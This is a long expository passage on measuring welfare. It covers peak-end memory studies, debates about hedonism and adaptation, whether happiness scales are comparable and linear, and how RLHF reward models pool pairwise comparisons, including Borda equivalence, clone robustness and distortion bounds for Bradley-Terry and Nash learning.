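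Twenty-two of the 32 participants chose the long trial. They had rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 throughout. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. We would expect this difference if the milder ending made the long trial attractive. In a second experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

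The preference for the long trial looks like a mistake by the participants' own standards rather than a reasonable taste for happy endings. Participants took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to, and most said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin add that when people see a long and a short profile side by side, they almost always choose the short one.

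The experiment matters for welfare orderings because it doesn't depend on the disputed parts of the theory. The first two conditions are enough to show that an extra period of pain can't raise the total, whatever function v we choose. We also don't have to compare one person's pain with another's, because the long trial contained more pain for each participant who still found the warmer water painful. But majority rule would rank the long trial above the short one, by 22 votes to 10. Asking more people wouldn't help, since most of them would make the same mistake.

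### Colonoscopies and everyday life

Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern in hospital patients, who reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The average of peak and final discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' later ratings of the whole procedure. Duration correlated at only 0.03 with those ratings, although the procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

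*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a later randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the colonoscope in place for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the procedure.

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
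| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients remembered the extended procedure as slightly better. The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance, and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories, reasons for the procedure and test results.

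The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people remember an experience with more total pain as less painful. Multiplying average pain by duration gives a total of about 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one, which is a fair estimate because average pain and duration were almost uncorrelated. The patients who had the extended procedure therefore remembered less pain without having reported more of it at the time. Average pain also predicted patients' memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or pain in the final minutes (0.33).

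*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this literature. It found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and later evaluations, but the average of all the moments did about as well. Duration had essentially no effect. Neglecting duration is therefore the more serious problem for anyone who wants to total up pleasure. Someone whose memory tracked the average perfectly would still have put the two series of discomfort ratings in the wrong order, because an average of 4.75 is lower than an average of 5. Memory should be a better guide when the episodes last equally long.

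Outside laboratories and hospitals, the pattern is less regular. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) compared 131,575 reports from 1,889 people during their daily lives with the same people's later judgements of the period, in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*. Peaks and ends had too much influence on the later judgements, but the amount depended on how the question was worded. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which people in three countries evaluated whole days. The average weighted by duration predicted their answers best, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Researchers can measure how large these errors are, and may be able to reduce them by asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, as Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest.

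### Less pain or a better memory

If a patient suffers a little longer during a procedure but remembers it more fondly, is the patient better off? Kahneman and Riis distinguish an experiencing self, who lives through each moment, from a remembering self, who remembers and evaluates them. They estimate that a waking day contains about 20,000 moments, nearly all of which are forgotten.

Hedonists can take memories into account, since remembering and dreading are also experiences. Three more minutes at a pain of 1.7 add 5.1 to the total pain. If the better memory later spares the patient ten minutes of dread at 1, the longer procedure reduces the total. The reduction could be much larger if the patient comes back and a doctor finds a cancer early. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts that extending procedures could improve health but objects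 to doing so without telling patients, who would probably regard the extra pain as important. If doctors tell them, the effect may disappear, but nobody yet knows whether it does.

We can't determine from evidence whether a good memory makes a life better if the person never recalls it. Kahneman himself came to doubt that moments were what mattered. Mitrouchev quotes a 2018 interview in which he said that people "want to be satisfied with their life" and don't want to be happy in the sense he had been measuring. This claim about what people want counts against hedonism only if getting what you want is what makes your life go well.

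### Hausman's objections to pleasure and preference

The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects that view as well as hedonism. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), he criticises economists and psychologists who think policy should aim at happiness instead of satisfying preferences, but he agrees that satisfying someone's actual preferences isn't the same as benefiting them. If Ben takes a factory job because he wrongly believes the factory is safe, he gets what he prefers but may be much worse off. Ann may knowingly give up her own comfort to look after a sick friend, so her choice doesn't show what is best for her.

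But it doesn't follow that welfare is pleasure. Hausman thinks that how well a life goes also depends on what the person does and how the parts of the life fit together. The best-known example supporting this kind of view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as the experience of writing a great novel or making friends, while you floated in a tank. If only pleasure matters, you should plug in for life, but many people say they wouldn't.

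Hedonists reply that the refusals may have other causes. People may distrust the machine, not want to abandon their families, or just prefer the life they know. We can test the last explanation by supposing that you have been in the machine all along. If you would hesitate to leave, your attachment to reality may have been partly an attachment to the familiar. Hedonists can add that friendship and achievement seem valuable because they reliably bring pleasure.

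Surveys could show how much of people's reluctance to enter the experience machine comes from distrust of it or a preference for the life they know, but not that people who still refuse after setting these aside are mistaken. The example stipulates that life in the machine is more pleasant, so the two sides have no further fact about pleasure to discover.

Hausman concludes that economists should keep using preferences, but as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists in. Preferences are good evidence when people know what they are choosing and are choosing for their own benefit. Mitrouchev also thinks we may have to return to decision utility, because he finds little significant evidence that it differs from experienced utility. The cold-water experiment shows that they can differ, but it involved about a minute of pain, and Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call their findings illustrative.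 Whether people misjudge careers or marriages in the same way is an empirical question. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin offer their theory for cases where someone has already decided, on other grounds, that experienced utility is a relevant standard, and they don't claim to have shown that pleasure is what matters.

### Adaptation to bad circumstances

Amartya Sen objects that people deprived for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and that it would be wrong to treat their losses as small for that reason. Suppose Cal has lived in a damp room for so long that he hardly notices it. Repairing it would raise his rating from 6 to 6.5. Ann stays in good hotels and is easily disappointed, and a better room would raise her rating from 6 to 7. A utilitarian who adds up the ratings would improve Ann's room rather than Cal's, even if the ratings are accurate and share a unit.

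The hedonist can answer, in part, that a single rating leaves out too much. Damp can make Cal ill, and a full total would include his bad nights and the years before he got used to the room. Counting these will often put his repair first, but it may not if he stays healthy.

Hedonists can also say that adaptation is sometimes a good thing. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin note that most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics aren't always miserable. They suggest that outsiders judge years of living with paraplegia by imagining the tragedy of becoming paraplegic. If Ben says after such an injury that he enjoys his life, it seems arrogant to insist that he must be wrong.

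Suppose his rating falls from 7 to 3 after the injury and climbs back to 6.5 within two years. A rise like this may reflect a change in his feelings or only in how he uses the numbers. Researchers can look for evidence by, for example, asking him to rate remembered experiences again or comparing his ratings with his facial expressions. But if they establish that his feelings have recovered, a hedonist will conclude that he has lost almost nothing, while someone who thinks that being able to walk matters in itself will say that he has lost a great deal and adapted to the loss.

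Relying on preferences instead of pleasure doesn't remove the difficulty, because people's preferences adapt too. Cal may have stopped looking for a dry room because he no longer expects to find one.

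## Whether people use pleasure scales in the same way

Even if Ann and Ben each rate their own pleasure accurately, we can add their ratings only if they use the scale in the same way. *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) divides this requirement into two conditions. Comparability means that a number stands for the same amount of feeling across people and times, so that Ann's 7 matches Ben's 7. Linearity means that every step on the scale marks an equal change in feeling, so that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 7 to 8.

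If both conditions hold, we can compare levels and units. If everyone's scale is uneven in the same way, we can compare only levels, and the sum may give the wrong ranking. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cal, moving from y to x takes Ann from 4 to 9, Ben from 6 to 3 and Cal from 6 to 5. Once we cancel the steps that appear in both the gains and the losses, x has more total pleasure only if the three steps from 6 to 9 are together larger than the step from 3 to 4 plus the step from 5 to 6. If all steps are equal, x leads by three steps to two. If each upper step is less than two thirds the size of each lower one, y leads.

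Plant adds that neither condition has to hold exactly. If some people say 7 where others would say 5, the differences cancel out in the average of a large group, as long as they are random. A systematic difference, such as Finns giving higher numbers than other people for the same feelings, would remain however many people we asked.

### A shared reading of the scale

Plant argues that people who want to be understood will tend to read a scale the same way. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers and listeners cooperate to understand each other, and on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't talk beforehand. Their most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

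Survey respondents face a similar problem, because the form rarely explains what a 10 means. Plant thinks two choices stand out. One is to treat the steps as equal, as on scales for height and weight. The other is to let the ends stand for the most and the least that anyone can realistically feel. If Ben set the top lower, he would run out of numbers on his best days, and if he set it higher, nobody could guess how much higher. Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a scale with larger steps towards both ends, to cover extreme feelings while still registering everyday changes. Plant replies that nobody who reads Ben's 8 could know how fast his steps grow. He claims only that people absorb the shared reading along with the rest of their language, not that they reason their way to it.

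The argument gives better support to the claim that people use the numbers in the same way than to the claim that the same number stands for the same amount of pleasure. Two strangers can both choose Grand Central as a meeting place, but Ann can't inspect Ben's best moments to check that her 10 is as pleasant as his. Plant interprets "7/10" as 70 per cent of the way from minimum to maximum happiness. If Ann and Ben each learned the maximum from their own lives, equal ratings show only that they are equally far along their own ranges, as under range normalisation. Plant replies that people share a biology and see one another fall in love, win tournaments and grieve. This is close to John Harsanyi's assumption that people are similar, so it won't persuade anyone who shares Lionel Robbins's doubts.

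### Evidence that the steps are equal

Plant reviews several studies of whether people use scales linearly, with each step standing for an equal change. The economist Andrew Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall". The marks correlated at 0.8 with measured height, and the relationship was almost linear. Bernard van Praag asked people to place six phrases, from "very bad" to "very good", on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and people generally spaced them about evenly. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart, and found that the answers changed by about as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If steps near the top stood for much larger changes in feeling, ratings there should hardly have changed.

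Each study supports conclusions about pleasure only if we make a further assumption. People who space heights evenly on a scale might still space feelings unevenly. Van Praag's participants may have spread out the six phrases because that is a tidy way to arrange them on a line. The week-to-week comparison assumes that happy people's feelings actually vary as much as unhappy people's.

A person may also use a scale differently over time. Caspar Kaiser studied a survey in which about 6,000 of 75,000 people said their lives had become better or worse over the past year, although their ratings had moved in the opposite direction. They may have misremembered or changed how they used the numbers. When Kaiser attributed every contradiction to a change in how people used the numbers, no important association changed direction. For example, people with higher incomes were still more satisfied.

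Plant argues that the numbers mean something similar in different countries, because safe, rich countries report the highest life satisfaction. Scandinavian countries report around 7.5 out of 10, while Afghanistan reports 2.4, a pattern that is hard to explain if the numbers have no shared meaning. But the countries would come in the same order even if the step from 2 to 3 were three times as large a difference in satisfaction as the step from 7 to 8, so the order doesn't show that the steps are equal. Plant calls his analysis speculative and concludes that researchers may reasonably treat the ratings as linear and comparable until better evidence appears.

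### Reversing a ranking by relabelling the answers

Bond and Lang (2019) are much less optimistic. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, they argue that surveys with answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose we code these answers as 1, 2 and 3. In group A, 40 per cent of people answer 1 and 60 per cent answer 3. In group B, everyone answers 2.

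| Amounts that the answers 1, 2 and 3 stand for | Average in A | Average in B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.2 | 2 | A |
| 1, 2.2, 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | tied |
| 1, 2.9, 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | B |

All three sets of labels keep the answers in the same order. If being pretty happy is nearly as good as being very happy, B ranks first, because nobody in B gives the lowest answer.

To find out when relabelling can reverse a lead, we can compare the shares of each group above each dividing line. Let d₁ be the size of the step from 1 to 2 and d₂ the size of the step from 2 to 3. Everyone in B is above the lower line, compared with 60 per cent of A. Nobody in B is above the upper line, compared with 60 per cent of A. A's lead is therefore

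−0.4d₁ + 0.6d₂,

which is positive when the steps are equal and negative when d₁ is more than one and a half times d₂. Now suppose that group C has 90 per cent above the lower line and 60 per cent above the upper one, while group D has 80 and 40 per cent. C's lead is 0.1d₁ + 0.2d₂, which is positive whatever the sizes of the steps. No relabelling can reverse a ranking if the leading group has at least as large a share above every line and a larger share above at least one.

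Fabian et al. (2024) point out that Bond and Lang also argue that people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. The people in D who answer 3 might be ecstatic, while those in C who answer 3 barely count as very happy. If we assume nothing about these differences, C's lead is certain only if nobody in C gives the lowest answer, nobody in D gives the highest, and the share of C giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of D giving the middle one. Bond and Lang say such conditions are unlikely ever to hold, and reject them in all nine areas of happiness research they examine.

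Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang reply that the ranking is then secure only if the two curves are equally wide. Suppose happiness averages 1 in one group, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.8 in another, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If we replace every amount h with eʰ, which keeps the order but stretches the top of the scale, the averages become 4.48 and 4.57, so the second group now has the higher average. In the working-paper version, Bond and Lang report that the choice between the bell curve and this stretched version determines whether we conclude that men have become happier relative to women, and whether we conclude that Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families leave their neighbourhoods, made people happier.

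### How far real scales bend

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses a scale on which 2 means 2.9. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) extended the test of dividing lines to regressions, which estimate how happiness varies with things like income when other factors stay the same. Plant quotes their finding that reversals are "impossible or implausible for almost all variables of interest". If relabelling can't reverse a result, they regard a reversal that relies on differences in happiness among people who gave the same answer as speculative.

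In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate how unequal a scale's steps must be to overturn a result. They divide the standard deviation of the step sizes by the largest standard deviation possible. This ratio, C, is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. In the example of A and B, the labels that produce a tie make the steps 60 and 40 per cent of the scale, so C is 0.2, and A stays ahead whenever C is lower. The labels 1, 2.9 and 3 have a C of 0.9.

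In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the US and the UK to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and then to move sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, C averaged 0.17 after the researchers allowed for people who hadn't bothered to move the sliders all the way. About 36 per cent of those who passed said they had meant the steps to be equal, and few had a C above 0.5. Other methods, including comparing people's ratings of their height and weight with the actual measurements, gave averages from 0.12 to 0.24.

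Kaiser and Lepinteur describe these bends as mild, although a C of 0.17 is more than half the average for sliders in random positions, which is only about 0.3. The bends seem to vary from person to person with little pattern, so they partly cancel out in a group's average. However, the sliders record how people think they read the numbers, and someone can intend equal steps without being able to check that the feelings behind them are equally spaced.

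The researchers then re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained 28,522 estimates. About 60 per cent of these estimates could reverse direction under some relabelling, but only about 25 per cent could do so under bends of up to 0.2. Bends of this size reversed almost none of the statistically significant estimates that the papers' conclusions depended on.

The sizes of effects were less certain than their directions. In a sample of 1.2 million Americans, it would take about $226,000 of extra income a year to offset the loss of satisfaction that goes with unemployment, if the steps on the scale are equal. With a C of 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. This uncertainty about size matters more for the utilitarian sum than the findings about direction do. A bend with a C of only about 0.05 could erase x's lead over y.

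### Rating the same imaginary life

Kaiser and Lepinteur set aside the question of whether one person's 6 means the same as another's. Researchers usually test this with vignettes, short descriptions of a person's life that everybody rates. If Ann rates the person in a vignette 6 and Ben rates the same person 4, researchers treat Ann's 6 and Ben's 4 as the same level and adjust Ann's and Ben's ratings of their own lives to match.

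Plant reports two studies that used this method. When Viola Angelini and colleagues adjusted life satisfaction scores across European countries, Denmark fell from first to third, but the average country's score changed by only about 0.2 on a five-point scale. In a worldwide comparison by the economist Mallory Montgomery, women reported slightly higher satisfaction than men (2.95 versus 2.93), but their average fell to 2.91 when she converted their answers to men's use of the scale.

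Both corrections require people to agree on how good the life in the vignette is, and to rate it by the same standards they use for their own. One of Angelini's vignettes describes John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems whose children and grandchildren visit regularly. About 30 per cent of Germans thought he was satisfied or very satisfied, and 20 per cent thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They may have disagreed about how good John's life was rather than about what the ratings meant. The economist Angus Deaton objected that readers whose own lives are very different may not be able to imagine John's at all.

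One remedy is for each vignette to say how the person in it feels. In a pilot study that Plant cites, adding lines such as "She is generally happy" made people's rankings of the vignettes more consistent. But this assumes that everyone means the same by "happy". Plant thinks this assumption is easier to accept, and cites a YouGov survey in which people placed adjectives such as "bad" and "fantastic" on a scale from 0 to 10, and their answers broadly overlapped. This is good evidence that people match words to numbers in similar ways, but Ann's "fantastic" could still describe a weaker feeling than Ben's.

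### Calibrating with circles

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, avoid some of these difficulties by asking people to rate things that everyone can see, such as the darkness of a circle or the curviness of a line, from 0 to 100. Because everyone sees the same picture, consistent differences between people's answers to these calibration questions should come from how they use the scale. The researchers gave 3,358 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk nine such questions and nine vignettes, and also asked them to rate many aspects of their own lives.

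They found that two numbers describe each person's use of the scale fairly well. If the average participant would rate something at w, person i's rating, apart from random error, is about

60 + αᵢ + βᵢ(w − 60).

The shifter, αᵢ, moves all of a person's ratings up or down, and its standard deviation was about 8 points. The stretcher, βᵢ, spreads them out or squeezes them together, and the researchers estimated that 95 per cent of people have a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6. With a shifter of zero, a person with a stretcher of 0.4 would give 68 to something the average participant rates at 80, and a person with a stretcher of 1.6 would give it 92.

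The same gain in pleasure therefore moves one person's rating four times as far as the other's, so adding up the ratings gives the first person four times the weight. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cal, suppose people vary this much when they rate pleasure, Ann and Ben are drawn at random, and Cal uses the scale as Ann does. About a quarter of the time, each of Ben's points would then stand for enough pleasure that x would lose its lead.

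Large samples help if people who use more of the scale gain and lose no more than others. Benjamin and colleagues found that demographic characteristics explained only 7 per cent of the variation in how high people's ratings tend to be (the shifter) and 14 per cent of the variation in how much of the scale they use (the stretcher), so most of the differences were between individuals within the same group. Correcting for differences in scale use hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with things like income and marriage, but it did change several results for anxiety. Correcting for both scale use and random error reduced the estimated variance of wellbeing by more than half, although about four fifths of this reduction came from removing the error.

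To check the method, the researchers asked participants to rate their height and weight from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with the figures participants gave in ordinary units. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight, where 1 would be a perfect match.

To apply the correction to pleasure, we have to assume that people use numbers for feelings much as they do for circles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to different kinds of question, while the rest depends on the subject. People's average ratings of the pictures correlated at only 0.12 with their average ratings of their lives. For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39, but this may be partly because people filled in missing details from their own lives. The Unjournal, a project that publishes reviews of research,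 gave an interim evaluation of the paper in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). One of its reviewers expects a forthcoming version to add data from a large representative sample, but notes that including calibration questions in a survey is costly.

We also can't learn from a circle how strongly Ben feels. If all his pleasures were a thousand times as intense as Ann's, as William Stanley Jevons imagined, he would still see the same shade of grey and could rate it exactly as she does. The correction would then leave both of their pleasure ratings unchanged.

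### Matching pleasure to sound

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk faced this problem in her research on taste. Because of genetic differences, some people barely taste a bitter chemical called PROP, while others find it intensely unpleasant. On an ordinary scale, two people may both call a taste "very strong" even if one of them experiences much stronger tastes, because each compares it with the other tastes they know.

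Bartoshuk and her colleagues used magnitude matching, in which people judge a taste against a sensation of another kind, such as the loudness of a tone. Researchers can use the same method for liking. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate a dessert at 7. Ann says her enjoyment is as strong as the loudness of an 80-decibel tone, and Ben matches his to a 90-decibel tone. An increase of 10 decibels roughly doubles how loud a sound seems. If Ann and Ben hear the tones alike, Ben enjoys the dessert about twice as much as Ann does, although their ratings are the same.

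The method can compare strong and weak tasters as long as the two groups hear equally well on average, even if individuals differ. This is plausible if the genes that affect taste don't affect hearing. People must also be able to compare the strength of a pleasure with the strength of a sound, which is harder than comparing two sounds.

Magnitude matching can therefore reveal differences in feeling that calibration with circles misses, but only if those differences don't extend to the sensation used as the standard. If Ben experiences everything twice as strongly as Ann, including sound, he will match the dessert to the same tone as she does. Bartoshuk also helped develop scales whose top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind. This stops people from resetting the scale for each kind of experience, but they may still imagine different maximums.

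### Neutral points and a test of shared scales

Even if everyone used the same scale with equal steps, we would still need to know which number is neutral. Happier Lives Institute's *Comparability linearity and neutrality pilot report* treats this as a separate issue from comparability and linearity. The obvious choice, the middle of the scale, may conflict with Plant's account. Suppose the worst suffering is twice as far from neutral as the greatest pleasure. If 0 and 10 stand for these limits and the steps are equal, neutral is at about 6.7. If people instead use 5 for neutral, each step below it covers twice as much feeling as each step above. That gives a C of 0.11, which is less than the average bend that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured, so their results don't rule out this use of the scale.

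A mistake about the neutral point can reverse a ranking that gives extra weight to suffering, as in the earlier example. Researchers could ask people what number they would give to a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and check how similar the answers are. If people use the scale for feelings the same way they use it for calibration questions, their answers will vary by at least several points out of 100.

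Plant can't think of a test that would settle whether scales are comparable. Benjamin and colleagues' results count against the idea that every individual uses numbers in the same way, but groups might still do so on average. The best evidence for this would be agreement between methods that rely on different assumptions. Suppose researchers gave large groups of Danes and Italians the same desserts, warm baths and pieces of music. If both groups used the scale in the same way, Danes and Italians who rated an experience at 7 would, on average, match it to equally loud tones. The two groups would also give the same circles and vignettes similar ratings. To test whether the steps on the scale are equal, the researchers could ask whether moving from 3 to 4 corresponds to the same increase in loudness as moving from 7 to 8.

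At least one of the methods' assumptions would be false if their results disagreed. If the results agreed, a sceptic would have to explain this by supposing either that one group feels everything more strongly, including sounds, or that several errors cancel out.

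## What pooled pairwise comparisons reveal about total welfare

If we ask Ann only which of two outcomes is more pleasant, she gives no number, so it doesn't matter how she would use a rating scale. Developers of language models collect many such comparisons, and researchers have worked out what we can learn from the pooled answers when people disagree.

### How a reward model pools comparisons

To train a reward model, a developer shows raters a prompt and several responses from a language model and asks which are better. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had each rater rank four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

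The developer then fits scores, r, to everyone's comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used for ETHICS. Every comparison counts equally, whoever made it. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write responses with high scores while keeping it close to its original behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

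Raters usually judge which response is better, for example more helpful or less harmful, not which is more pleasant. But the results below depend only on the form of the data, a list of winners and losers without the raters' names. So they also hold if each entry records which of two outcomes somebody found more pleasant. A person's "reward" from an outcome is then the pleasure they get from it.

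### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose the data are unlimited and each response can have any score, independently of the others. Let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons between y and z that y wins. At the lowest possible loss, a slight change in r(y) makes no difference. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y, z),

where both averages are over responses z drawn from those that raters compared, and a response ties with itself. The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y. The right side is y's actual win rate, which is its Borda score expressed as a proportion. The left side rises with r(y), and it does so in the same way for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

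*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed what the equation implies when raters differ in ways the reward model can't observe.

For example, suppose six people rank three responses y, x, z from best to worst, three people rank them x, z, y, and one person ranks them z, y, x. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

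| | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| y against x | 70% | 54% |
| x against z | 90% | 74% |
| y against z | 60% | 76% |

The predictions are wrong by 16 percentage points for every pair, but each response's average predicted win rate is right. In both the actual and the predicted rates, y wins 65 per cent of the time on average against the other two responses, x wins 60 per cent and z wins 25 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks y first, x second and z last.

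### Near-duplicates

Now suppose the language model also produces z′, a rewording of z that people like about as much. Nobody has changed their mind about x, y or z, but x does better than y against z, and this now counts twice. x wins an average of 70 per cent of its comparisons with the other three responses, and y wins 63 per cent of its own, so x overtakes y. The predicted chance that y beats x falls from 54 to 44 per cent, although seven people in ten still prefer y. Showing raters z twice as often, without any rewording, would also put x ahead.

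Language models often produce many wordings of the same answer, so the fitted ranking can depend on what a model tends to write as well as on what people like. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the reward function, and proves that standard reward learning isn't robust. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the comparison set. A response and its near-copy would then share roughly the weight that the response had alone.

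The remedy needs a measure of similarity, and it isn't obvious what that should be for pleasures. Two concert seats a few metres apart may be equally pleasant for Ann even though one is behind a pillar. Someone has to decide whether outcomes are similar when their descriptions are similar or when they feel similar, and whose feelings should count if they feel similar to Ann but not to Ben.

### The same choices from different amounts of pleasure

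Even with a perfect list of outcomes, comparisons don't reveal which outcome has the larger total. Consider two populations choosing between x and y:

| | 60% of people | 40% of people | Average gain from having x instead of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | prefer y by 1 | prefer x by 10 | 4 − 0.6 = +3.4 |
| Second population | prefer y by 1 | prefer x by 1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |

If people reliably choose what they prefer, y wins 60 per cent of the comparisons in both populations. The reward model scores y 0.41 higher than x in both, although x has the larger total welfare in the first population. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise.

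Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' comparisons, it mentions the grant less often. The change saves most users a little time but seriously harms students who could not work out how to pay for college without that information.

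Mistakes can carry some information about strength of preference, because people are more likely to choose the outcome they like less when their preference is weak. Suppose a person whose rewards from x and y differ by d chooses the better one with probability σ(βd), where a higher β means more reliable choices. If β is 1, x wins 56 per cent of comparisons in the first population and 45 per cent in the second, so the outcome with the larger total now wins in both.

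But a third population produces the same data as the first. If about 64 per cent of people prefer x by 2 and 36 per cent prefer y by 10, x again wins 56 per cent of comparisons, although the average gain now favours y by about 2.3. People who prefer an outcome by 2 already choose it 88 per cent of the time. Those who prefer one by 10 care five times as much, but they can't choose it more than 100 per cent of the time, so the data don't reflect most of the difference in strength.

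Halpern and colleagues point out that win rates would reliably identify the larger total only if the chance of choosing an outcome increased linearly with the strength of preference. The curve σ is nearly linear for small differences, so mistakes are most informative when everyone is often unsure. If we could observe one person making the same choice many times, we could infer the strength of their preference from how often they made mistakes, but we can't do this with anonymous data containing one comparison per person.

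### Distortion and Nash learning

Even if we can't identify the best outcome, we may be able to find one that isn't much worse. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest available average reward to the average reward a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. They assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's mistakes follow the formula above, with the same β.

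Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable by constructing a case in which every pair of responses ties. Suppose β is 10. About 4.8 per cent of people get a reward of 1 from response a and nothing from any other. The remaining 95.2 per cent get nothing from a and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses against it only 52.5 per cent of the time because the difference in reward is so small for them. Response a therefore wins exactly half of its comparisons. All the other pairs also split evenly, so with one comparison from each person, no method can identify a. The average reward is 0.048 from a and about 0.0095 from any other response, so choosing another response gives about a fifth of the reward that was possible. If the list of responses is long, a guess will almost always miss a.

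In general, no method that uses one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a lottery, which gives each response a probability of being chosen rather than a score. The lottery must win at least half the time on average against any other lottery, and voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the ten-person example, it would choose y, and adding an exact copy of z would make no difference, although Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can affect the lottery. In the earlier majority cycle over three ways to share ten units of pleasure, the lottery would give each a one-third chance.

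The proof of the guarantee is short. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Let ℓ be its average slope from 0 to β. For any rewards u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv).

Let u be a person's reward from the Nash lottery's choice and v their reward from the best response. The lottery wins at least half the time against the best response, so the left side of the inequality averages at least zero, and so does the right side. A quarter of the lottery's average reward is therefore at least ℓ times the best response's average reward. This means the distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound.

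For Bradley-Terry reward learning, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the Nash bound, if the developer always picks the response with the highest score:

| β | How often someone chooses a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 | Nash learning | Bradley-Terry, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for Bradley-Terry learning lies between the values in the last two columns, and is at least about β when β is large. The values in both columns grow without limit as choices become more reliable, because reliable choices show which option someone prefers but not by how much.

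Nash learning determines how often to choose each response but doesn't rank them all, so it doesn't produce a welfare ordering. It also can't recover information that isn't in the data. When people choose reliably in the 60–40 example, it always picks y, even in the population where x has the much larger total.

### When training must stay close to the original model

The limit for Bradley-Terry learning no longer holds when the developer has to keep the language model close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and β is 10. One person in 5,000 gets a reward of 1 from b and nothing from a or c. Everyone else gets 0.1 from a, nothing from b and 1 from c. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a few people strongly prefer it. If c appears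 in the comparisons 30,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c determine the scores, and b scores higher than a.

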